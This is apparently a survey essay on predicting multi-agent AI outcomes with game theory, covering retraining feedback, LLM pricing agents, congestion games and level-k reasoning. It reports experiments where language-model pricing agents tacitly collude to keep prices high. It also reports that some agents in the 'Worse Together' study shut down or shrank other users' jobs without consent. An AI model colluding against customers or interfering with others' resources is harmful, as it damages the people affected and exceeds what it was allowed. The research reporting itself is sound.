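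Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining selects for when feedback is strong. He assumes that outcomes have a part that does not depend on the model, the *stable signal*, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. For a video site, this means

expected watch time = signal + feedback × predicted watch time

The feedback arises because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Hardt adds a penalty, δ, for large predictions. Retraining then settles if the feedback is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it settle however strong the feedback is.

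Suppose two videos have signals of 1 and 3 minutes, and the feedback is 2. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty δ of 3, they settle at 0.5 and 1.5 minutes. People watch for 2 and 6 minutes, so both predictions are far too low, but they are in the same proportion as the signals.

Hardt suggests that the signal might be a video's quality. It could equally be the pull of a sensational title, since the signal only has to be independent of the model. The proportions also change if some videos gain more from prominence than others. If the feedback for the first video were 3.5, its prediction would settle at 2 minutes, above the 1.5 minutes predicted for the better video.

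Hardt's model can also predict where retraining will end. The bank's first three forecasts were 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The second step was half the size of the first, so the feedback is 0.5. The signal is then 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, and the final forecast will be 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Two rounds of retraining are therefore enough to predict the size of the eventual effect. However, the calculation relies on the response being linear and constant over time, and Hardt shows that it can fail if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds.

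### Does training against a fixed world undermine itself?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, June 2026) extended the argument from predictions to AI agents in general. Developers train language models on fixed text, optimise them against a frozen reward model and test them on fixed benchmarks, none of which reacts to the system. After deployment, people, institutions and other software do react, as when pricing algorithms respond to each other. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach to training and testing *solipsistic*. They call it *self-undermining* when a change that improves performance in training reduces performance in deployment. Economists have a similar worry about policy, known as the Lucas critique.

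The paper sketches a proof of one part of this argument, that training is self-undermining if everyone's responses are smooth, harm the system and are strong enough. The total effect of a change in the system is its direct effect plus the effect of those responses. Suppose a change would improve performance by 1 if nobody reacted, and each unit of reaction lowers it by 0.4. With two units of reaction, performance still rises by 0.2, but with three it falls by 0.2.

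This is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions, since the proof does not show that responses will be harmful or strong. In the loan example, the borrowers' response helps the forecaster. If the default rate had stayed at 30 percent, a forecast of 0.6 would have had a loss of 0.30, but the response reduced it to 0.24.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the argument with real cases of adaptation. Search engines fit it best, because website owners find new tricks after each change to the ranking, and the engine has to change again. The other cases show that people adapt, but not that the system gets worse as a result. People who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, so they need it more. Car insurers that monitor driving may get more careful drivers, which would benefit the insurers. The paper opens with an imaginary case, in which restaurant-booking agents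 make phantom reservations until fully booked restaurants stand empty.

The main thesis, that an extremely capable system trained in this way is unlikely to be cooperative, is conjecture. Cooperation here means taking part in the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Part of the argument is that more capable systems exploit patterns more deeply and so provoke stronger reactions. This is plausible, but the proposition does not prove it.

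Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a capable system cannot be relied on to predict how others will respond, because large deployments create situations with no precedent, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. They add that perfect prediction would still not make it legitimate to impose an outcome on people who had no say in it.

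The point about precedent is strongest when a single large deployment might push a society into a bad equilibrium that is hard to leave. It is weaker when a developer can deploy, observe and adjust many times, because the methods of Hardt and of Farina and Perdomo learn from responses as they occur. But those methods are designed to reach stable outcomes, and a bad equilibrium can also be stable.

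Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems against counterparts that adapt strategically, and say no current evaluation meets all their requirements. One difficulty is making simulated people respond as real ones would.

### How strong are the responses in practice?

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how far a search engine can steer its users. They started from the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results each time a participant searched. More than 80 people used it over five months, making about 57,000 searches.

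Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with added advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66 percent. What people click on therefore depends on the order of results as well as their preferences, and a search engine's model influences its own data far too much to treat the effect as a small correction.

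The experiment measured a small group of participants' immediate responses to a few arrangements. It did not measure how website owners would redesign their pages after a lasting change in the ranking, or whether users would learn to scroll further.

Measuring a whole distribution map would be much harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that contains one. Each deployment reveals the response to only one model, loan applicants may take years to adapt, and deploying a bad model just to see what happens could be unethical. Most experiments in the field therefore add an invented response to real records, as the credit simulation did. These experiments can test whether an algorithm works when people respond as assumed, but not whether people respond that way.

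## Can game theory foresee that pricing agents will keep prices high?

When two rival shops let software set their prices, each program adapts to the other. Economists worry that this will lead to *tacit collusion*, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Collusion generally breaks antitrust law only if there is an agreement, so programs that arrive at high prices separately might not break it. Decades ago, game theorists worked out the conditions under which such prices can last, so pricing is a good test of what their theory can predict about AI agents.

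### How patience holds a price up

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each chooses a high or a low price every morning. If both choose the low price, each earns £1,000 that day. If both choose the high price, each earns £1,200. If only one chooses the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns £1,500, while the other earns £800. On any single day, a station earns more with the low price whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is the competitive outcome, in which both charge the low price.

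In a *repeated game*, the same players meet many times and can react to earlier rounds. In the *grim-trigger strategy*, for example, a player charges the high price until anyone charges the low one, then charges the low price forever.

Whether this threat works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of a pound earned in the next period. A station with a δ of 0 cares only about today, and one with a δ near 1 cares almost as much about tomorrow. If its rival follows the grim-trigger strategy, a station can expect

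from keeping the high price: 12 + 12δ + 12δ² + … = 12/(1 − δ)

from cutting it: 15 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 15 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

With a δ of 0.7, keeping the price is worth 40 and cutting it about 38. With a δ of 0.5, keeping it is worth 24 and cutting it 25. The two are equal when δ is

(deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit) = (15 − 12)/(15 − 10) = 0.6

Both stations have to be at least this patient. If one has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the second will cut its price on the first day, so the first has no reason to start high. The same threat could also do some good. It could keep the titles of Ana and Ben, the video makers who both ended up with bait titles, honest if each had a δ of at least two-thirds.

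Software tends to make sellers patient in this sense, because it can change prices often. A firm that values a pound next year at 95 pence has a daily discount factor above 0.999. By this formula, collusion is possible in a great many markets, but that does not show whether a program would ever end up colluding.

### Programs that arrived at high prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that pricing agents can keep prices high. They simulated a market in which two programs competed using *Q-learning*. Each program kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from each price in each situation. It mostly chose the price with the highest expected profit, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the table with the result. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47,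 and the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose, was about 1.92.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. By then their profits were, on average, 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64 percent when three programs competed and 56 percent when four did.

To test whether prices were high because the programs punished price cuts or only because they had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54, and in most cases prices returned to their original level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. Punishment was therefore keeping prices high, as the theory requires, but it was much more forgiving than a grim trigger, which never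 appeared. A program that experiments will eventually cut its price by accident, and under a grim trigger that would start an endless price war.

According to the patience formula, the monopoly price can be sustained in this market only if δ is at least about 0.4. In the simulations, the extra profit shrank gradually as patience fell, and at δ = 0.35 it was 16 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The theory correctly predicted that lower patience would reduce the extra profit, but it predicted a sudden collapse instead of a gradual decline.

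Few firms would wait through hundreds of thousands of rounds of bad prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided that wait by putting GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, kept notes, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding. The researchers tried two prompts, with 21 runs each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. A prompt that stressed profit brought the agents close to monopoly profits. A prompt that said undercutting a competitor usually increases sales led to an average price of 1.69. When the researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average was 1.79.

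Because a simulation can restart from any point, the researchers could also test directly whether an agent's notes affected its prices. They went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

When they told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the instruction did not say how strongly to prefer earlier profit. An agent that took it to mean a δ of 0.8, for example, would still be far above the threshold of 0.4, and the theory would not rule out the same prices.

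### Predictions about unequal sellers

Most of these experiments used identical agents, but real competitors differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the grim-trigger model to predict which differences between agents should matter, then tests those predictions in experiments. Its results, updated in January 2026, are the closest this field has to a fair test of the theory.

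Their first prediction was that unequal patience would weaken collusion, for the reason the two petrol stations illustrate. The second concerned data. If a seller's rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the patience the seller needs rises to

(deviation − collusive) / (deviation − collusive + ρ × (collusive − competitive))

where each word stands for the profit in that case. For the petrol stations this is 3/(3 + 2ρ). It is 0.6 if the rival always notices, 0.75 if it notices half the time, and 1 if it never notices, which no seller can reach.

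The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and competed in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used. The prompt gave each agent its discount factor but not the demand formula, and it did not mention grim triggers. In the unequal-data condition, one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could see only its own records. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds.

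| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one with δ = 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both with δ = 0 | 1.47 | 0% |

Both predictions about direction were correct. A smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern. Prices were 57 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36 percent above it with unequal patience and 42 percent above it with unequal data.

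The model is less reliable on how far prices rise. Taken literally, it predicts no collusion when one seller has a δ of 0 or can never detect a price cut, yet prices stayed 10 percent up in the first case and 7 percent up in the second. Part of the reason is that the model allows only two prices. With a full range of prices, a patient seller can keep its own price high, and its rival usually does best by charging more too. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. Under the market's demand formula, the impatient agent's best response was about 1.55, but that would have earned it only about 1 percent more.

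In a typical run with unequal data, the agent with less information kept its price at 1.60 while the other charged 1.55. The undercut agent did not retaliate, so Calvano and colleagues would probably not count this as collusion. It looks more like one seller failing to compete.

GPT-5-mini's prices were even stranger. Its patient pairs charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At 2.31, two sellers would each earn only about 7 percent more than under competition. Its impatient pairs charged 1.05, barely above cost, although the theory predicted 1.47.

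### Adding sellers

Economists have long expected collusion to become harder as sellers are added, because each has more customers to gain by undercutting. Keppo and colleagues tested this with patient agents. Collusion reached 22 percent with two agents, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. The rise from two agents to three contradicts the classical argument.

However, these percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls when more sellers enter. The next table recalculates them from the market's demand formula. It also shows how patient sellers must be to sustain the monopoly price under a grim trigger, assuming that a cheating seller picks its most profitable price.

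| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above competitive level | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.62 |

Three agents settled on the monopoly price. Five agents did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest final price in each run, and even that is 15 percent above the competitive level for five sellers. The usual advice that more competitors protect customers still holds from three sellers upwards, but less strongly than the published 3 percent suggests.

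The patience needed to sustain the monopoly price rises with the number of sellers, as the classical argument implies. But it stays far below the agents' 0.95, so the theory allows the monopoly price in all four markets. The theory doesn't explain why three agents should reach that price and five should not.

Keppo and colleagues also tested two kinds of difference between agents that their model does not cover. When they paired the 32-billion-parameter agent with one of 14 billion, prices stayed 21 percent above the competitive level, almost the same as for agents of equal size, but took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. When they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices were 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had finished learning and 8 percent above if it was still learning, and did not settle in either case. They suggest that regulators could encourage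 competitors to use different kinds of algorithm.

### Do mixed markets protect customers?

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested a kind of diversity that is probably more common, in which sellers buy their agents from different AI companies. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee tried eleven combinations in September 2026, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table covers eight of them and measures collusion as Calvano and colleagues did, by how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the sellers captured.

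| Four sellers using | Share of the profit gap | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| All four | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT agents had a negative score even though their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Over all the runs, mixed markets scored 31 percent and unmixed ones 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average unmixed one. The evidence for each two-model mix is weaker, since none of those effects remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

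Lee traces the pattern to how the models begin. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. The agents then undercut each other for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude mostly stopped reacting and prices stayed where they were. From then on, Gemini answered a new undercut with a cut of its own only 22 percent of the time. This was far from a grim trigger, and it let other agents profit at Gemini's expense. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned more. This fits an older theory of price leadership, in which the firm holding the price up gains least. But Lee had expected no consistent order among the models, so the theory explains the result only in hindsight.

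In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied how the agents were deployed. They also used a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and competition should push prices down to about cost. When they paired seven ordinary learning algorithms in every combination, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached this competitive region after ten million rounds.

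Whether language models kept prices high depended on the setup. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and named one price each round could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary every 25 rounds, and replied with a probability for each possible price, moved towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. When agents with different setups competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

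These studies reach different conclusions about whether diversity protects customers. Keppo and colleagues recommend it, Lee finds that mixing models does not reduce collusion by itself, and Bichler and colleagues find mixtures that keep prices up. The results differ partly because the studies mixed different kinds of agents. A Q-learning program jumps between prices in ways a language model can't easily follow, while two language models from different companies may behave quite similarly.

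The disagreement about causes is harder to settle. Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, whereas Bichler and colleagues say that the model and prompt alone do not determine the outcome. Lee used only one setup, so his experiment could not have shown whether the setup matters. Running his four models in each setup that Bichler and colleagues compared would show how much the model and the setup each matter.

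### Petrol stations in Germany

All of these markets are simulated. The best-known evidence from a real market is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. According to Lee's summary, profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

This fits the theory, in which collusion needs both sellers to take part. It also counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the software is just better at finding profitable prices, because a station that adopted it alone should then have gained too. But station owners choose when to buy software, and places where both have bought it may differ in other ways. Higher margins also don't show whether the programs punish price cuts.

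Prices can rise even when the two sellers use different technology. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who showed that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all sellers' prices go up.

### Why the theory can't pick a price

The *folk theorem*, the central result about repeated games, is roughly that if players are patient enough, suitable threats can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the competitive one. In the two-seller market with a δ of 0.95, a grim trigger can support any shared price from 1.47 to about 2.31, or 0 to 57 percent above the competitive level. DeepSeek's 22 percent lies inside that range and GPT-5-mini's 57 percent is at the top of it, so neither result could have counted against the theory.

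The theorem cannot narrow this down because it takes the sellers' expectations as given. If each expects the other to charge 1.80 and to punish anything lower, charging 1.80 is a best response. The same is true of 1.60. The theorem doesn't explain how two sellers come to expect one price rather than the other. Bichler and colleagues call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". In the experiments, the selection came from things the theory leaves out, such as Gemini's tendency to open at 3.00 or a sentence about undercutting in the prompt.

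Repeated-game theory has therefore succeeded at the weakest of the three kinds of prediction, that a harm is possible. Economists had shown that high prices could last without an agreement long before any program learned to charge them. The theory has partly succeeded at the second kind. It correctly predicted the effects of unequal patience and unequal data with two different language models, but it also predicted that a third seller would make collusion harder, and adding one raised prices.

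The theory also did well in a test that changed the sellers' payoffs. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Under the prompt that stressed profit, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 percent under the other prompt. Garra then charged the agents expected damages for high prices, an idea taken from an economic model of cartels. As that model predicts, prices fell, and under the profit prompt they came close to the competitive level. A written warning had a smaller effect. By contrast, when Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04. Game theory does little to explain why a warning works so much better on one model than on another.

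Game theory has not been shown to predict how much prices will rise or when. A company could estimate the size of the rise by running the actual agents against each other before launch, but the results can mislead. Lee ran each market 20 times, ten on each of two consecutive days, with identical settings. In the market that mixed Gemini and GPT, the agents earned 5 percent of the profit gap on the first day and 65 percent on the second.

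## Can game theory foresee how agents share roads, budgets and calendars?

When agents share a road or a server, game theory often predicts a single outcome, so an experiment can show that the theory is wrong. Repeated pricing games are harder to test because they have so many equilibria that almost any price is consistent with the theory. The standard model of shared resources is the *congestion game*, in which players choose among resources that become slower or more expensive as more players use them.

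### A new road that makes every trip longer

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a network in which 18 drivers choose between two routes across town. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's penalty is 10 times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, where the penalty is always 210. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. If nine drivers take each route, each driver's total penalty is 90 + 210 = 300. A driver who switched would have a penalty of 310, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

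Now the city builds a free link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it has a cost of 90 + 100 = 190. A narrow stretch costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it, so switching from a wide stretch to a narrow one always lowers a driver's cost. In the new equilibrium everyone takes the link, at a cost of 180 + 180 = 360 each. Nobody goes back to an old route, because that would cost 390. Yet all 18 were better off before the link existed. This is *Braess's paradox*. According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), researchers have observed it in New York, Boston and Seoul. The link raises each driver's cost by 20 percent here, and by a third in the version used by *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025).

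The theory predicts people's choices fairly well. In a 2009 laboratory experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, an average of 14.8 of 18 people took the link over 40 rounds. Goodyear and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents running on GPT-4o, and the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.7 depending on how the prompt described earlier rounds. Agents came closest to equilibrium when they saw a short summary of their own choices and of how much they would have saved on the best route. They were furthest from it when they saw a full transcript with everyone's choices. In this network, agents that were further from equilibrium had shorter trips.

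In a congestion game, drivers who switch one at a time, each to a faster route, are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium eventually. This is not guaranteed if they all switch at once, as copies of one model may do.

### One sentence of warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents a simpler problem. The agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every morning for 60 days. A trip took

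minutes = 20 + 80 × the road's share of drivers

With 25 drivers on each road, everyone travels for 60 minutes and nobody can gain by switching. This is also the lowest possible average travel time, so the equilibrium is best for the group as a whole. Each agent knew the rules and its own last five trips, and the researchers prompted it to consider how other drivers might react. They varied only the morning broadcast.

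| Broadcast | Average share on the busier road | Agents changing road each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 73% | 66% | 71 minutes |
| Which road was emptier yesterday | 63% | about 70% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning | 97% | 7% | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, the agents swung from one road to the other. In one run they began with 21 on the first road and 29 on the second, and two days later the split was 2 to 48. A broadcast recommending the emptier road nearly solved the problem. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Almost every agent stayed away from that road, so it was still nearly empty the next morning, when the broadcast recommended it again with the same warning.

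With a split of 47 to 3, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need only 26.4 minutes, so this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. The agents had ample opportunity to discover this, but none of the ten runs escaped this outcome, even when the researchers continued them to day 100.

Replacing the warning with yesterday's travel times on day 31 cut the average trip to about 70 minutes within a few days, although nearly everyone first rushed to the empty road and jammed it. Warning only some agents worked better. About 69 percent of agents who saw travel times chose yesterday's emptier road, compared with 4 percent of those who got the warning, so the two tendencies should roughly cancel out if 29 percent of agents get the warning and the rest see travel times. In groups of 20, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning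 all 20 raised it to 95.

The effect was weaker in some other models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also did better when it could reason before answering. Its trips then averaged 70 to 75 minutes, although it still avoided the recommended road more after the warning. But reasoning did not help every model. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes. It did not get stuck when reasoning was switched off.

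### People in the same traffic

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for short trips. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when players saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and warning. Choosing routes by coin toss would also have averaged 62 minutes. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes under the same two conditions, but the researchers ran those groups separately and offered the agents no bonus.

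Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which may be why they stayed balanced as a group. After the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people. Earlier research on the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it isn't too full, is consistent with this. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) summarises that research as showing that varied strategies matter more than sophisticated ones for keeping attendance near capacity.

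In a further experiment, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 66.5 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 80.2 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. With 15 agents on one road, the group's average trip is shortest when all five people take the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, for an average of 70. The people came very close to this split. They did not need to understand the agents, since staying on a fast road and leaving a slow one would lead to the same result. The researchers filled the groups with more people first, so some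 of the difference between rows may come from who signed up when. But the gap between people and agents within the same group is large, and an overall average would not show it. If these had been real commutes, the customers who delegated the choice to agents would have lost the most time.

### Nine jobs and two servers

The same researchers found a similar failure with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Each agent had one job to complete before a deadline. The larger of two servers had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers then showed the agents a record of a successful request to it when nine jobs and one round remained. The larger server could complete six jobs and the smaller one two, so the best possible total was eight.

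Agents running on four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, sent nearly every request to the larger server and completed about six jobs. If eight agents choose the larger server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of completing its job there but is certain to complete it at the smaller one, so this was not an equilibrium either. Because the agents all saw the same prompt and could not communicate, a fairer benchmark is the *mixed equilibrium*, in which each agent chooses at random with the same probabilities. Here, each would choose the larger server 81 percent of the time, and together they would complete 7.3 jobs on average. Agents running on a fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake, sending two-thirds of their requests to the smaller server and completing 4.9 jobs.

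The agents were not told that nine jobs remained, and adding this information for two of the models made no consistent difference. Putting a different random number in each agent's prompt, without explanation, helped some models more. With different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs, up from 6.00, but it completed only 5.12 when every agent in a group had the same number. The two conditions used exactly the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Gemini also improved with different numbers, while Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending everything to the larger server.

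Once a forecaster knows that all the agents will make the same choice, the loss is easy to calculate. With nine jobs left, crowding onto the larger server wastes two places. With six jobs left, or with a second round, it wastes none. Haiku's results matched this calculation exactly in all four settings the researchers tried. Game theory supplied the payoffs, but the calculation also depended on knowing what the agents would choose, which the researchers learned by watching them.

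### One agent each, or one for everybody?

Real agents can usually send messages and plan ahead, which might let them avoid such pile-ups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for a shared resource. In some runs, each user had a separate agent that could message the others. In other runs, one *coordinator* handled everyone's requests.

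Game theory predicts that, if everyone plays perfectly, a team can at best match a coordinator, because the coordinator can carry out any plan the team could. The table gives results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best achievable.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
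| Programmers' queue for a software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

The prediction was right in direction, but mostly not for the reasons a congestion game would suggest. Such a game predicts that selfish agents will overuse a shared budget, and the teams did waste money on jobs they never finished. But in the larger teams, most agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs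 with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent that behaves badly towards other users may still help the group's total.

At the clinic, fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead, even though many of them already had the facts they needed. Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message each other. Among the personal assistants, the user's request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it when it paid.

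Small changes fixed much of this. Telling the clinic agents not to pass urgent patients off to any alternative, along with two instructions about following up, raised the teams to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators. When payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without the change. None of these changes altered the users' goals or the available resources, so a model containing only those would have predicted no improvement.

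### What should replace best response?

Behavioural economists often drop the assumption that players respond to what the others actually do. In *level-k reasoning*, players think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player does not think about others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

The usual illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22 and level 3 guesses 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, but people guess about 37 on average.

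This idea fits the two roads surprisingly well. Suppose level-0 drivers stay on yesterday's road. Level-1 drivers then take the road that was emptier yesterday, and level-2 drivers avoid it because they expect a rush there. Without the broadcast warning, the GPT agents took yesterday's emptier road 96 percent of the time, like level-1 players. With it, they did so 4 percent of the time, like level-2 players. The one-sentence warning seems to have moved them up one level, and they stayed there for 100 days.

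Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models generally behave like this, with each model picking a level it associates with a type of game and sticking to it. He tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In the guessing game, larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they were thinking further ahead. But the largest always guessed 44.4, which is not on the ladder above but is the second step of one that starts from 100. The level we assign to a player therefore depends on where we assume its thinking starts.

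Teo also used a game in which four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so the group gains but the giver loses. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. This supports the idea that the models do not revise their level as they learn about the other players. However, the overall fit to human behaviour was poor, with a gap of 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The models are also small, older and from a single family.

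Newer models do not seem to have a fixed level. According to Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, many games cannot reveal a player's level because several levels lead to the same choice. The two-road example has this problem, since levels 1 and 3 would choose the same road. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games where every level up to at least 9 acts differently. In one, two players each ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive that amount, plus 24 more if they ask for exactly 2 less than their opponent. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

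When the prompt described the opponent's reasoning level, three of the four models chose the correct answer in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped one step short on harder problems. The models made few mistakes in working out each best response, and most of their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps. When they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves, accuracy stayed above 80 percent in the points game but fell to between 10 and 18 percent in an auction and below 3 percent in a bargaining game. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a model's level measured in one game will hold in another.

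Another approach still assumes each agent plays its best response, but changes the agent's objective. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents play a *Cournot game*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In their example, a firm that produces x units earns x × (15 − total output). In equilibrium, two firms each produce 5 units and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents started at 5, and by the fifth round both had settled on 3.75.

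Yao and colleagues explain this by assuming that each agent maximises its own profit plus θ times the other's, minus a penalty for choosing a different quantity. A θ of 0 gives the equilibrium and a θ of 1 gives the best joint outcome. The model fits the agents' choices well, but it is bound to, because the researchers calculate θ from those choices. Forecasting requires a rule for how θ will change. They propose one, based on the same experiments, that multiplies θ by the fraction of rounds remaining. That rule cannot produce a θ of 1 after the game has started, yet in their own example θ rises from 0 to 1 over the first five rounds. The rule does capture the end of the game, when the agents go back to pursuing their own profit.

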